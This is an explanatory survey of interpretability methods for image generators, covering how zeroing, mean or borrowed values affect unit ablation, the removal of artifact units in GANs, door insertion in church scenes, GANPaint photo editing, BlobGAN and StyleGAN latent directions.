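*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of language models, describes a problem with switching units off by setting them to zero. It compares a unit's values on two matched inputs and finds that zero is neutral only if it lies midway between them. Units that specialize in a task rarely rest at zero. The same reasoning applies to a generator. If a unit has the value 6 where there are trees and 2 where there are none, setting it to zero pushes it past its normal treeless value, to a level that the later layers may never have received. If its treeless value is −2, zero takes it only three quarters of the way from "tree"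 to "no tree", and some of the tree may remain. Setting units to zero can therefore be too strong an intervention for one object and too weak for another, which would distort any comparison between people and chairs.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists the 2020 study by Bau and colleagues among those that use zero ablation. It divides the damage from any ablation into two kinds, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat one input as another or push the model into a state that never occurred in training.

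To reduce spoofing, they replace a component with the constant that does the least damage on average. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, so any extra damage from using zero must be spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, an early language model, by giving it sentences to complete with the right person's name. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 33.0% as much as the component's mean value, and 17.7% as much as a value resampled from another input.

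These figures don't apply directly to removing trees. Li and Janson want to know how well a model could perform without a component, so they count all spoofing as error. Someone removing trees wants the later layers to process the scene as one without trees, which is a useful form of spoofing. Spoofing is a problem here only if it puts those layers in an unfamiliar state. That would probably damage the picture generally, but in the tree experiment the buildings stayed intact and the images still looked realistic.

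The choice of value can nevertheless reverse a conclusion, as Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026) showed in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. They studied models that convert photographs into features for other programs to use. Besides the vectors for each patch of the photograph, these models have a few "register" vectors that belong to no particular place. The researchers replaced the registers in one such model, DINOv3, and measured how well the features still served two tasks:

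| Registers replaced with | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (unaltered) | 62.0% | 78.5% |
| zeros | 25.4% | 47.6% |
| their mean values | 62.1% | 78.6% |
| random noise with the usual mean and spread | 62.0% | 78.6% |
| values from other images | 62.0% | 78.6% |

The rows for the other replacements show that the model needs the registers to have ordinary values, but not the values that belong to the particular photograph. Zeros alone would have made the registers seem indispensable. Parodi and colleagues also replaced another vector in these models, which summarizes the whole photograph. Accuracy was only 0.1% whether they used zeros or the vector's mean, so in that case the model needed the information itself.

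Some studies have found that zeroing units does little damage by itself, or even less than setting them to their means. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), zeroing units in convolutional image classifiers did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. These networks are closer in design to a Progressive GAN than language models are, although they classify images instead of generating them. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's score on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 when researchers zeroed five important components and by 36.3 when they set those components to their means. Zeroing five random components lowered the score by only about 6.

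*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers a fairly simple explanation for the disagreement. It compares zero and mean ablation in seven families of language models. In five families, the average activation is close to zero, and the two methods gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541. Whether zero is a fair choice for the tree units therefore depends on their usual activations, which anyone with the generator can measure.

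The amount replaced also matters. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zeros, means and resampled values gave results within seven percentage points of each other when researchers replaced only the components needed for a language model's prediction. When they kept those components and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampled values. The zeros had also removed the parts of the model that counteracted the prediction. Ablating 20 of 512 units is closer to the smaller replacement, so the choice of replacement value may matter less there.

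### Borrowing values from another image

Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, tested image generators by replacing channel values instead of setting them to zero. They generated two images and copied the values of a group of channels from the second into the feature map of the first. The later layers then produced a hybrid image. The generator had produced every copied value itself, so no individual channel had an abnormal value.

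The researchers group channels that affect the same parts of the picture, without using a segmentation network. To find those parts, they replace each channel's values with values from many random images and record which pixels change. In the simpler face generators, three groups worked well, one each for the background, the face and the hair. Replacing the hair group's values in one person's image with those from another person's image gave the first person the second person's hair without changing the face. Image quality, measured by FID in a more advanced face generator, declined only slightly.

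This supports the tree experiment's general claim that particular sets of channels control particular parts of the picture, without setting any channels to zero. Besserve and colleagues also argue that it is better to study groups of channels than single ones, because the values of many channels are closely related. In the more advanced generators, they had to change a group in two successive layers to get a noticeable effect.

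Borrowed values have a weakness too, because each may be normal by itself but combine with the rest of the featuremap in a way the generator would never produce. Besserve and colleagues call a change "faithful" if every resulting image is one that the original generator could have made. They show that borrowing guarantees a faithful change only when the group and the remaining channels can take their values independently.

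Researchers could also use this method to test the chairs better, by replacing the chair units' values with those the same units take on patches of bare floor. Values from a random conference room, or the mean, would mostly replace one set of chairs with another, since nearly every picture has them. If the chairs vanished with the bare-floor values, zero would have been the wrong value for "off". If they survived even with hundreds of units replaced in this way, Bau and colleagues would have a much stronger case that the generator cannot leave them out.

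## Removing visual artifacts by switching units off

Generators sometimes produce artifacts, which are defects that no photograph contains, such as stains, smeared textures and transparent walls. The segmentation network has no class for artifacts, so dissection can't find the units that help produce them. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues found such units by eye, then ablated them as they had the tree units.

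### Twenty units in ten minutes

The researchers generated 1,000 images. For each of the 512 units in layer4, they looked at the ten images in which that unit was most active and flagged the unit if these images had noticeable artifacts. They found 20 artifact units in about ten minutes.

To test the repair, the researchers measured FID between 10,000 generated images in which the flagged units were highly active and 50,000 real photographs. They also paid people to judge whether altered images looked more realistic than the originals, collecting 20,000 judgments on 1,000 images per method.

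| Units switched off | FID | Altered image preferred |
|---|---|---|
| none | 43.16 | – |
| 20 artifact units | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units | 43.17 | 49.9% |

Switching off 20 random units left FID almost unchanged, and people preferred each of the two versions about half the time, so ablating just any 20 units does not help.

A preference of 72.4% is a clear improvement, but fewer than 72.4% of the images may have been repaired. If people always chose the repaired image when it was visibly better and guessed otherwise, this result would require only 45% of the images to be visibly better.

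### Scores from selected images

All of these scores come from images chosen because the artifact units were highly active in them. The starting FID of 43.16 therefore measures an unusually bad sample of the generator's output, and the fall to 27.14 measures how much the repair helps that sample. If the 10,000 images came from a pool of 200,000, as in the automatic method described below, they would be 5% of that pool.

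Bau and colleagues write that their change to the network "beats state-of-the-art GANs models". The scores don't support this, because they compare a generator with its own unaltered version on images where it does badly. Researchers normally measure a GAN's FID on random images, where the artifact units would often be inactive, leaving less to repair.

The repair could make the model slightly worse overall, because the 20 units are off in every image, including those that had no artifacts, and some of these units may also help draw ordinary things. In the example pictures, the parts without artifacts stay the same, which suggests that this damage is small. Measuring FID on images from random latent vectors before and after ablation would show whether the model got worse.

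### Choosing units by their FID

Bau and colleagues also automated the search. They generated 200,000 images and, for each unit, selected the 10,000 in which it was most active. They then measured the FID between these images and 50,000 real photographs. Most units had low FIDs, but a few had very high ones, which suggests that those few units are most active in unrealistic images.

The 20 units with the worst scores included 10 of the 20 that people had flagged. A random choice of 20 units would include fewer than one flagged unit on average. Ablating the 20 worst-scoring units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.6, almost as far as ablating the flagged units did. Ablating all 30 units from the two lists lowered it to 26.1.

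The automatic list did surprisingly well even though it left half of the hand-picked units on. The ten shared units may cause most of the damage, or the other ten on the automatic list may cause damage that people overlooked. Switching off only the shared ten would help show which.

A unit can have a high FID even when its images look realistic. For example, a unit active only in images of churches at night would score badly even if every image were perfect, because most real church photographs show daylight. In *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021) found that unit 134 of layer6 in a church generator had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, although the images in which it was most active looked natural.

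### Training a classifier to find the defects

Tousi and colleagues instead looked for units that are active in the defective part of a picture. They labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or artifact, and trained a classifier to tell normal images, artifact images and real photographs apart. They then used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions that most influenced a classifier's decision, to get a rough mask of each defect without drawing it by hand.

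The remaining steps resemble dissection, with "defect" in place of an object class. A unit's region is where its values are in their top 0.5%. The unit's defective score is the IoU between this region and the defect mask, averaged over the artifact images.

Ablating the 20 highest-scoring units in layer6 removed some defects, such as odd shadows, but not holes in walls or errors in texture. Several units contribute to each type of artifact, and the top 20 left out some of the texture units. Ablating 15 texture units that the researchers picked by hand fixed the texture. Ablating more units was a poor solution. As the number grew, a stain in one church picture shrank, but the trees and the church deteriorated, and FID rose steeply.

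The researchers therefore spread a weaker change over several layers. Starting from the first convolutional layer, they scale down the 20% of units with the highest defective scores, compute the next layer from the result, and repeat this up to layer6. Each chosen unit's new value is:

new value = λ × (1 − defective score) × old value

The scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and λ is 0.9. A unit with a score of 0.5 keeps 45% of its value, and a unit with a score of 1 keeps none of it.

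They tested the methods on 1,000 artifact images from each of three Progressive GANs:

| Images | Church FID | Face FID | Bedroom FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact images, unaltered | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Units chosen by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units chosen by defective score | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
| Correction over several layers | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, unaltered | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

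Relative to the target in the last row, correction over several layers closed 94% of the gap between artifact and normal images for churches, 64% for bedrooms and only 23% for faces. Choosing units by FID made the faces worse. These scores aren't comparable with those in *GAN Dissection*, because FID tends to be higher when calculated from fewer images.

People then examined 500 corrected images from each generator. They relabelled 54.5% of the churches, 53% of the faces and 46.8% of the bedrooms as normal, and judged that at least 86% of the images in each group had improved. Some of the relabelling may be due to chance, since people looking at the unaltered images again would probably call a few of them normal too.

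The test images again have known defects, but artifacts were common in these generators' output. Tousi and colleagues labelled 17% of the church images, 39% of the faces and 41% of the bedrooms as artifacts. A repair that works on half of such images could noticeably improve the output as a whole if it leaves the normal images intact.

Switching units off sometimes changes more than the defect. Some people in the generated images lost their glasses in attempts to correct the background, and one church changed shape. The method also did little for StyleGAN2, where FID on 100 artifact images fell only from 117.91 to 113.08.

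### Rarely active neurons

*An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021) tries to find the sources of artifacts without labelling images. It reports that neurons in artifact regions are often active only within a small, bounded part of latent space, and it looks for units whose activity rises and falls sharply as the latent vector changes.

Choi, Chang and Choi (2022), in *Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?*, used a simpler sign, how often a neuron is active. Each neuron is a single number in the featuremap, at one channel and one location, and it counts as active when it is above zero. They estimated how often each neuron is active from 30,000 latent vectors. To repair an image, they set to zero every neuron that is active in that image but in at most 30% of images overall.

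The researchers labelled 10,000 images generated by a StyleGAN2 trained on faces and found artifacts in 1,300. Switching off the rarely active neurons in three early layers lowered the FID of these 1,300 images from 48.9 to 29.6. This was the best result from 24 combinations of layers and cut-offs tried on the same images, so it slightly overstates the improvement, but several other combinations scored between 30 and 36. Switching off a random 30% of the active neurons in the same three layers raised the FID to 178.0.

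The rare neurons also contribute to variety. Choi and colleagues selected two groups from 50,000 faces, the 2,000 with the most active rare neurons and the 2,000 with the fewest. They measured precision, roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall, roughly the share of real images that the generated ones cover. The group with the fewest active rare neurons had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.22, while the group with the most had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.48. Switching off rare neurons may therefore remove unusual but realistic features along with the artifacts. Testing only on artifact images doesn't measure how much variety the other images lose.

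### The blobs in StyleGAN

Most images from the original StyleGAN contain a blob that looks like a water droplet. In the paper that introduced StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues traced the blobs to a step in the network's design. Even when the blob is hard to see in the image, it is present in every channel from the 64×64 layers onwards, and it grows stronger at higher resolutions. Because the blob is in every one of these channels, there is no small group of blob units to switch off.

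StyleGAN rescaled each channel separately, subtracting its average over the whole grid and dividing by its standard deviation. This discards how strong each channel is relative to the others. Karras and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to get around this by producing a very high value in one small area.

Suppose a channel has 64 × 64 = 4,096 values, half of them 1 and half −1. The standard deviation is 1, so rescaling changes nothing. Raising one value to 640 increases the standard deviation to about 10, so rescaling shrinks all the other values to about a tenth of their size. The generator can therefore control the strength of the channel everywhere else by varying the height of this spike, but the spike produces a visible blob.

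Two findings support this explanation. The blobs disappeared when the researchers removed the rescaling step. Also, the perhaps 0.1% of StyleGAN images in which the blob fails to form are severely corrupted. In one example, the facial features became too strong at the next resolution and several new blobs appeared. Erasing the spike from a trained StyleGAN would probably do similar damage, because later layers depend on its effect.

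StyleGAN2 rescales the weights instead of the featuremap. If w′ is a weight after the style has scaled it, the layer uses:

w″ = w′ / √(Σ w′² + ε)

The sum covers all the weights that feed one output channel, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The formula uses no values from the feature map, so a spike can no longer change the strength of the rest of the channel. Generators trained with this design no longer produced the blobs.

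FID barely improved. For faces it fell from 4.40 to 4.39, although the change had removed a defect found in most images. Evidently, an artifact that is obvious to people can have almost no effect on FID, so an automatic search that scores units by FID could miss it.

Ablating artifact units takes minutes and works on a finished model, but it doesn't explain why the generator learned to produce the artifact, and a new generator trained the same way may develop similar units. Redesigning StyleGAN's normalization required explaining the blobs and training a new network, but it removed their cause. The StyleGAN case also shows that a strange-looking activation can serve a necessary function, so it is worth finding out what it does before switching it off.

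### Artifacts in current image generators

Diffusion models generate an image in steps, so researchers can look for when an artifact appears as well as which units are involved. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Score Analysis for Understanding and Correcting Diffusion Artifacts*, found that artifacts typically emerge in a middle phase, after the model has formed a rough average picture and before it refines the details. In the affected regions, the model's estimates change abruptly from one step to the next. Their method detects these changes and corrects them while the image is still forming.

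*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) applies the same idea inside the network. It compares features with a running average over the previous steps and selects those that deviate most. The selection depends on how features behave in each image, whereas *GAN Dissection* switches off the same 20 units for every image.

Better masks could also help find artifact units. *DiffDoctor* (2025) trains a detector to estimate the probability that each pixel belongs to an artifact, such as a distorted hand, an extra finger or a watermark. Such a detector could replace the rough Grad-CAM masks.

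Transformers have an anomaly that resembles the StyleGAN blob. They represent each patch of an image as a vector, called a token, and a few of these tokens can become abnormally large. In *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that generates the features of a separate image encoder. They first excluded the largest 0.1% of the encoder's tokens from the training loss, but FID worsened slightly, from 5.89 to 6.06. They concluded that the large tokens are a symptom of damaged information about the individual patches.

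Adding registers, the extra vectors that DINOv3 also has, worked better. Adding them to the encoder lowered FID to 4.63, and adding them to the diffusion model as well lowered it to 4.58. This is closer to the StyleGAN2 redesign than to ablation, though registers seem to move the outliers out of the image rather than prevent them.

Channels with abnormally large values can also be essential. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested five text-to-image models, including versions of FLUX, Qwen-Image and SANA. Setting the few channels with the largest average values to zero severely damaged the images, while zeroing the same number of channels with the smallest averages had little effect.

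This contrast comes partly from how they chose the channels, since zeroing a channel with a huge average tends to change it far more than zeroing one whose average is already near zero. Replacing the large channels with their averages would be a fairer test, as with the registers in DINOv3.

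## Adding doors to church scenes and where doors fail to appear

Insertion, the reverse of ablation, tests whether units can add an object where there was none. Bau and colleagues tried this with doors in the church generator and found that forcing the units to the same values produces a door in some places and nothing in others. They ran one version of the experiment in *GAN Dissection* and another in the 2020 study.

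### Choosing which values to force

Ablation sets every unit to zero, but insertion needs a suitable high value for each unit. *GAN Dissection* uses k, the unit's average value in places where the generator draws doors. Locations that contain more of a door count for more:

k_u = E[d × r_u] / E[d]

Here r_u is the value of unit u at a location, d is the share of that location that a door covers, and E is the average over many images and locations. If a unit's value is 8 where a door covers half the location, 2 where a door covers a tenth, and 1 where there is no door, then k is (0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / (0.5 + 0.1) = 7. A plain average of the values at the two locations with doors would be 5. The weighting matters at layer4 because each location covers about 32×32 pixels, so a location that contains the edge of a door may be mostly wall.

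The researchers took the 20 layer4 units that ranked highest for doors in the ACE search and set them to k at one location of the grid. They left the other 492 units at that location, and all units elsewhere, unchanged.

The 2020 study instead takes the 20 units with the highest door IoU and sets each one to its dissection threshold, the level that only 1% of the unit's values exceed. How this threshold compares with k depends on how common doors are. For a unit active only on doors, the threshold equals the median door value if doors cover 2% of the picture area, but is below every door value if they cover less than 1%. The 2020 insertion may therefore have been weaker than the earlier one.

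| | *GAN Dissection* | 2020 study |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units with | the strongest causal effect on doors | the highest IoU with doors |
| Forced value | weighted average where doors occur | top-1% level |
| Places tested | randomly chosen locations | all 64 locations in each of 10,000 images |
| Measure | causal effect for each kind of background | new door pixels for each kind of background |

### Where doors appear

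In both versions, doors appeared on buildings, most easily where there was already a window, and almost never in trees or in the sky. *GAN Dissection* found that brick walls were also good places for doors. If the building already had a door nearby, the insertion sometimes enlarged that door instead of adding another.

Windows may work so well because a window is already a framed opening in a wall. The 492 unforced units at a window may have values close to those they would have at a door. The segmentation network could also exaggerate the effect, since a small change to a window might switch its label to "door".

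The new doors differed in size, angle, material and style, and each fitted its building. On the project page, Bau and colleagues describe a big stone wall that gets a heavy door facing left and a little hut that gets a small curtain door facing right. The 20 units that add a door were forced to the same values every time, so these differences must come from the rest of the featuremap.

The two sets of 20 units in these experiments rarely produce a door in the sky, but some other set might do so more often. The ACE search, which chose one set, tested insertion only where a door can appear. Ranking units by IoU, which chose the other, has a similar bias because the doors in unaltered pictures are on buildings.

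### Following the change through later layers

To see what happens to a failed insertion, Bau and colleagues forced the door units on at single locations of layer4 and compared every later featuremap with the original. They divided the change in each channel by the channel's usual magnitude, then averaged over the channels:

effect at a layer = average of |new value − old value| / usual magnitude

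A channel that typically has values around 2 and changes by 0.5 therefore contributes 0.25. Without this step, channels with large values would dominate the result.

The effect grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer12. At layer14 it was larger for insertions near a building than for those near trees or sky.

Forcing the units to k should change layer4 more in the sky than on a wall, because the forced values are the same everywhere and the units are probably less active in the sky to begin with. So a smaller initial change probably doesn't explain the difference in results.

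The result at layer14 is less informative than it may seem, because layer15 only converts layer14 into colours, so a visible door requires a large change at layer14. It would be more informative to know at which layer insertions that produce a visible change begin to differ from those that don't. If they differ at layer5, the first weighted sums after the insertion already depend on whether the door is in the sky. If they begin to differ only around layer10, the door signal passes through several layers before it fades. The growth up to layer12 also needs a comparison with 20 random units, since forcing any units to high values might produce similar growth.

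*GAN Dissection* leaves two questions open: why a door can't be inserted in the sky, and how the later layers suppress the signal.

### Why no door appears in the sky

Bau came to think that the generator had learned a rule. In MIT News' *Rewriting the rules of machine-generated art*, he compares it to an "if" statement in a program. His 2021 thesis refers to a "computational rule that prevents doors from being drawn" where they would make no sense.

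Training could produce such a rule because a discriminator can easily recognize a picture with a door in the sky as fake. If the early layers sometimes gave door values to a patch of sky, as they probably often did early in training, training would push the later layers to cancel them. Units active in the sky would then have negative weights into the channels that draw doors.

But the door could also fail to appear without any such rule, because 20 units may not be enough to draw it. Suppose a channel in the next layer helps to draw door frames. It receives +3 from the door units and +3 from units that are active on walls, and the layer subtracts a constant 4. On a wall the result is 2. In the sky the wall units contribute nothing, so the result is −1, which the layer shrinks to −0.2. In this example the door fails to appear because the wall units' contribution is missing, not because the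 sky cancels it.

A trained generator also rarely, if ever, produces door values in 20 units and sky values in the other 492 on its own, so training would have done little to make the later layers turn this combination into a door.

Inserting a door in the sky typically has no visible effect, although an unfamiliar mixture of door and sky features might leave a smudge. This is weak evidence that the network has learned a rule against doors in the sky, because the sky could also stay clean if the features needed to support a door were missing there.

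The lack of doors in the sky can't be mainly due to the segmentation network missing badly drawn ones. People looking at the pictures don't see doors there either, and the measurements at layer14, which don't use the segmentation network, also show a weaker effect in the sky. The network does make more mistakes on unrealistic pictures, though, so mislabelling could distort the exact counts.

A learned rule is hard to distinguish from missing support. Because the generator's weights are available, researchers could split each weighted sum in layer5 into contributions from the door units, the other units at that location and the neighbouring locations. If there is a rule, the sky units should subtract from the channels that the door units raise. If support is missing instead, the sky units should contribute little, while on buildings the wall units should add the support that the sky units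 don't.

Copying all 512 values from a real door into the sky would also help. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested patches of a featuremap with all other locations set to zero. From layer4 onwards in a Progressive GAN, such a patch usually produces the same object as it does in the full picture. A complete door patch should therefore contain most of what the later layers need. If it produced a door in the sky, the 20-unit insertion probably failed because the other units lacked the right values. If it produced a door by itself but not in the sky, the surrounding sky must be preventing it, which would support the idea of a rule.

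Researchers could also repeat the insertion on versions of the generator saved during training. If doors appeared in the sky early on but stopped appearing as the pictures improved, the generator's later layers had probably learned to suppress them.

Each of these explanations may be partly right. In the 2020 talk *Rewriting Generative Networks*, Bau still calls doors in the sky "a difficult case", even for a method that changes the generator's weights.

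### Painting with units

GANPaint is an interactive tool that uses insertion and ablation to edit generated pictures. The user picks an object, such as a door, a tree or a dome, and brushes over part of the picture. Under the brush, the program sets the 20 units for that object to high values to add it, or to zero to erase it. In one example from the 2020 study, the user paints a dome over a steeple, and the later layers generate a dome that joins smoothly to the building.

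The tool has the same limits as the door experiment. Antonio Torralba, one of the researchers, told MIT News that the tool might draw nothing if the user puts an object in an impossible location. The brush is also coarse because layer4 has only 64 locations, and even a thin stroke can affect an area of 32×32 pixels or more.

### Editing real photographs

Painting on a photograph is harder, because the program first has to find a featuremap from which the generator can reproduce it. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, find it much as in the study of missing objects, by improving a network's first estimate step by step. They minimize:

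difference in pixels + 10 × difference in a classifier's features

The second term makes the reconstruction resemble the photograph in its shapes and textures as well as in the colour of each pixel.

As in that study, reconstructions of real photographs keep the general layout but lose details and some objects. The photograph also has to show the right kind of scene. In the earlier study, Bau and colleagues found that a church generator makes indoor photographs look like outdoor scenes.

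The user then paints on the picture, which changes the layer4 featuremap r as follows:

new r = (1 − α) × r + α × s × p

Here α is 1 for the object's units at the painted locations and 0 everywhere else, p is each unit's average value for the object, and s is a strength the user chooses. Setting s to 0 removes the object, and raising s strengthens the object. Users can also take p from a reference picture to copy the appearance of its trees or domes.

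If the generator drew the final picture from this featuremap alone, the details missing from the reconstruction would still be missing. Bau and colleagues therefore adapt the later layers to the photograph. They keep the weights but multiply the output of each late layer i by 1 + δ_i, where δ_i has a separate value for every number in the featuremap. A small network learns these corrections by minimizing:

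difference from the photograph outside the painted area + 0.1 × Σ ‖δ_i‖²

The early layers stay the same, so the labelled units keep their meaning. The second term keeps the corrections small. Adjusting the late layers' weights directly fits the photograph too closely and creates artifacts when the user edits the picture. The program uses weights fitted this way only for a quick preview. The full correction takes 1,000 steps and just under 30 seconds. In a test on unedited pictures, the typical error was about 3% of the brightness range after 1,000 steps and about 6% after 100.

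Pan, Zhan and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Deep Generative Prior for Versatile Image Restoration and Manipulation*, also adjust the generator to match a photograph. They use this to restore missing colours, patches and resolution, and to edit pictures.

To test the realism of their edits, Bau and colleagues asked 206 people to compare their results with those of other methods. Four of these methods cut the new object out of the generated picture and blend it into the photograph. The researchers collected 1,200 comparisons for each method, all on the same 20 edited pictures:

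| Alternative method | Preferred to the full method |
|---|---|
| Colour transfer | 16.8% |
| Error-tolerant compositing | 43.6% |
| Poisson blending | 44.2% |
| Laplacian pyramid blending | 47.2% |
| Generator without adaptation | 37.4% |
| Generator with weights fitted to the photograph | 33.1% |

The full method beat both simpler ways of using the generator, but its lead over Laplacian blending is too small to be convincing. Even if the 1,200 comparisons were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time. They aren't independent, because they reuse 20 pictures, and another set of pictures could easily have reversed the order.

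The study measured how well an inserted object fitted into the photograph, but not how often the requested object appeared. In one failed edit, zeroing the chair units left shapes like chair legs on the floor, much as chairs remained in the conference rooms after ablation. The tool also can't add objects that the generator doesn't draw, such as cars in front of a church, but the adapted layers can preserve a car that is already in the photograph.

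### New windows and bright tabletops

Adding a window to a kitchen can brighten a shiny tabletop elsewhere in the picture. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* credits the photo-editing work with this observation and shows examples from a Progressive GAN. Reflections appear on the table when the researchers add windows and fade when they remove them.

Bau shows the effect on a photograph of his own kitchen. The first reconstruction was missing several objects, including the microwave and the stove. They returned when he fitted the generator's weights as well as the latent vector. Switching on window units then added a window but also caused reflections and distortions elsewhere in the picture.

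Bau and colleagues generated 15 kitchens twice for a later experiment on reversing the reflections, once with the window units on and once with them off. A person marked areas far from the windows where the reflected light differed. Both pictures in a pair come from the same latent vector, so switching the window units must have caused the difference. But the 15 kitchens don't show how often a new window brightens a table, or by how much. To find out, researchers could measure the brightness of tabletops in a large random sample.

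The generator's design limits how far this effect can reach. If an experimenter changes one location of layer4, doubling the grid and computing the 3×3 sums of layer5 spreads the change over 4×4 locations, and layer6 extends it to 6×6. Each later pair of layers doubles the grid and spreads the change twice more, so it covers 16×16 locations at layer8, 36×36 at layer10, 76×76 at layer12 and 156×156 pixels at layer14.

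The original location covers 32×32 pixels, so the change can reach at most 62 pixels beyond it on each side, about a quarter of the picture's width. A new window that covers several locations can affect anything within that distance of any of them. It can therefore brighten a nearby table, but not one on the opposite side of the picture.

The generator could produce these reflections by learning that tables near windows are often bright in photographs of kitchens, without calculating how light travels. Moving the inserted window would be a harder test. If the highlight moved or changed shape as it would in a real room, the generator would have learned more than this association.

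### Moving whole objects in BlobGAN

In a Progressive GAN, researchers have to find the units for an object after training. *BlobGAN* (Epstein, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces a generator that represents a scene as a set of ellipses, or blobs. One network turns random numbers into the position, size, shape, angle and features of each blob. A second network, based on StyleGAN2, turns the blobs into a picture. Training doesn't assign blobs to particular objects, but individual blobs come to control beds, windows or tables.

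A blob's opacity at any point is:

opacity = σ(s − d)

Here s sets the size of the blob, d is the squared distance from its centre, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. If s is 3, the opacity at the centre is 0.95. If s is −10, the opacity is almost zero everywhere, which removes the blob. When blobs overlap, those in front hide those behind, so moving a dresser can reveal what was behind it.

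Epstein and colleagues moved furniture around bedrooms, removed beds and copied a ceiling fan to make a room with two. Bedrooms without beds are extremely rare in the training photographs, so removing the beds weakens the idea that a generator can't leave out an object that almost every photograph contains, at least for a generator built this way.

BlobGAN also offers some support for the idea that doors fail in the sky because the resulting mixture of values is unlike those in training. Moving a blob moves all of its features together, whereas inserting a door changes only 20 of 512 units. The researchers also shifted the blobs at random by up to about 10 pixels during training, so the second network was trained on objects slightly out of place. But adding a second fan to a ceiling is a much milder test than adding a door to the sky, and the two generators differ in many other ways.

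Context still matters in BlobGAN. Epstein and colleagues took properties of an object in one generated bedroom, such as the position and size of a bed, and imposed them on another bedroom. They chose the second bedroom either at random or by searching for random numbers that naturally produce a room with a matching object. The search takes about a second. They then measured FID and the IoU between the object's regions before and after the edit:

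| Object | FID, random room | FID, matching room | IoU, random room | IoU, matching room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 6.41 | 4.75 | 17.4% | 27.2% |
| Bed | 10.88 | 7.12 | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Painting | 6.31 | 4.58 | 7.7% | 13.0% |

Matching rooms gave more realistic pictures and kept the object closer to its original place in all three cases. The bed had the worst FID in a random room, perhaps because it is so large that the other furniture has to fit around it. The low IoU for paintings may be partly due to their size, since moving a small object by a few pixels removes much of the overlap.

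In the random rooms, objects often appeared, disappeared, turned or became deformed. An object in the wrong context can therefore come out badly drawn, or it can fail to appear at all, as the doors did in the sky. Both outcomes would be failures in a count of recognizable objects, but a deformed bed shows that the later layers did respond to the blob.

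## Editing StyleGAN images by single channels and by latent directions

An editor can turn a person's hair grey in a StyleGAN2 image by changing a single style channel or by moving the latent vector along a latent direction, which changes nearly all the style channels at once. Single channels have given cleaner edits for narrow attributes such as grey hair. Broad changes, such as making a person older or turning their head, still require latent directions.

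### Four sets of numbers to edit

An editor can intervene at four stages between the random input and the picture. For a generator of 1024×1024-pixel images, they are:

| Space | How many numbers | What one number affects |
|---|---|---|
| Z, the random input | 512 | potentially every layer, through the mapping network |
| W, the mapping network's output | 512 | every layer |
| W+, a separate copy of w for each layer | 18 × 512 = 9,216 | one layer |
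| S, or StyleSpace, the style channels | 9,088 | one channel of one layer |

A latent direction n in W is a list of 512 numbers. The edit adds a multiple of it to w:

w′ = w + αn

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Each layer computes its styles as s = Aw + b, where A is a matrix of learned weights and b is a list of constants, so the new styles are s + αAn. Each style depends on a weighted sum of all 512 numbers in w, so in general every style changes. A single-channel edit adds α to one style and leaves the other 9,087 unchanged.

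Moving w can almost never produce a single-channel edit, because its 512 numbers can't set 9,088 styles independently. Editing one channel therefore gives the later layers a combination of styles that they probably never received in training. Setting a unit to zero can also give later layers unfamiliar input, but moderate changes to one style usually leave the picture realistic.

### Directions from a classifier's boundary

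In *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) found latent directions for five facial attributes: pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. They generated 500,000 faces and scored each one with a network trained on labelled photographs. For each attribute, they took the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two groups using only their latent vectors. The classifier learns a flat boundary in latent space, and the direction n is a vector of length 1 perpendicular to it. Adding αn to a latent vector moves it a distance α towards the side with, for example, eyeglasses.

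In a Progressive GAN, each boundary correctly sorted over 95% of the extreme faces held back for testing and over 75% of the remaining 480,000, many of which are borderline cases. But the edits also changed attributes they weren't meant to change. Moving along the age direction raised the age score by 0.50 and the "male" score by 0.35. Moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the "male" score by 0.37, more than it raised the eyeglasses score (0.24). These attributes also occur together in the training photographs, where older men are more likely to wear glasses.

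To reduce a side effect, Shen and colleagues subtract the part of one direction that points along another:

corrected direction = n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂

If the eyeglasses direction n₁ were (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction n₂ were (1, 0), the corrected direction would be (0, 0.8). Moving along it would not change the distance to the gender boundary.

In StyleGAN's W space, the five directions are already almost at right angles, so the correction changes them very little. But making a person look older still tends to add glasses, so directions at right angles don't guarantee independent attributes. This may be because a flat boundary only approximates where an attribute changes.

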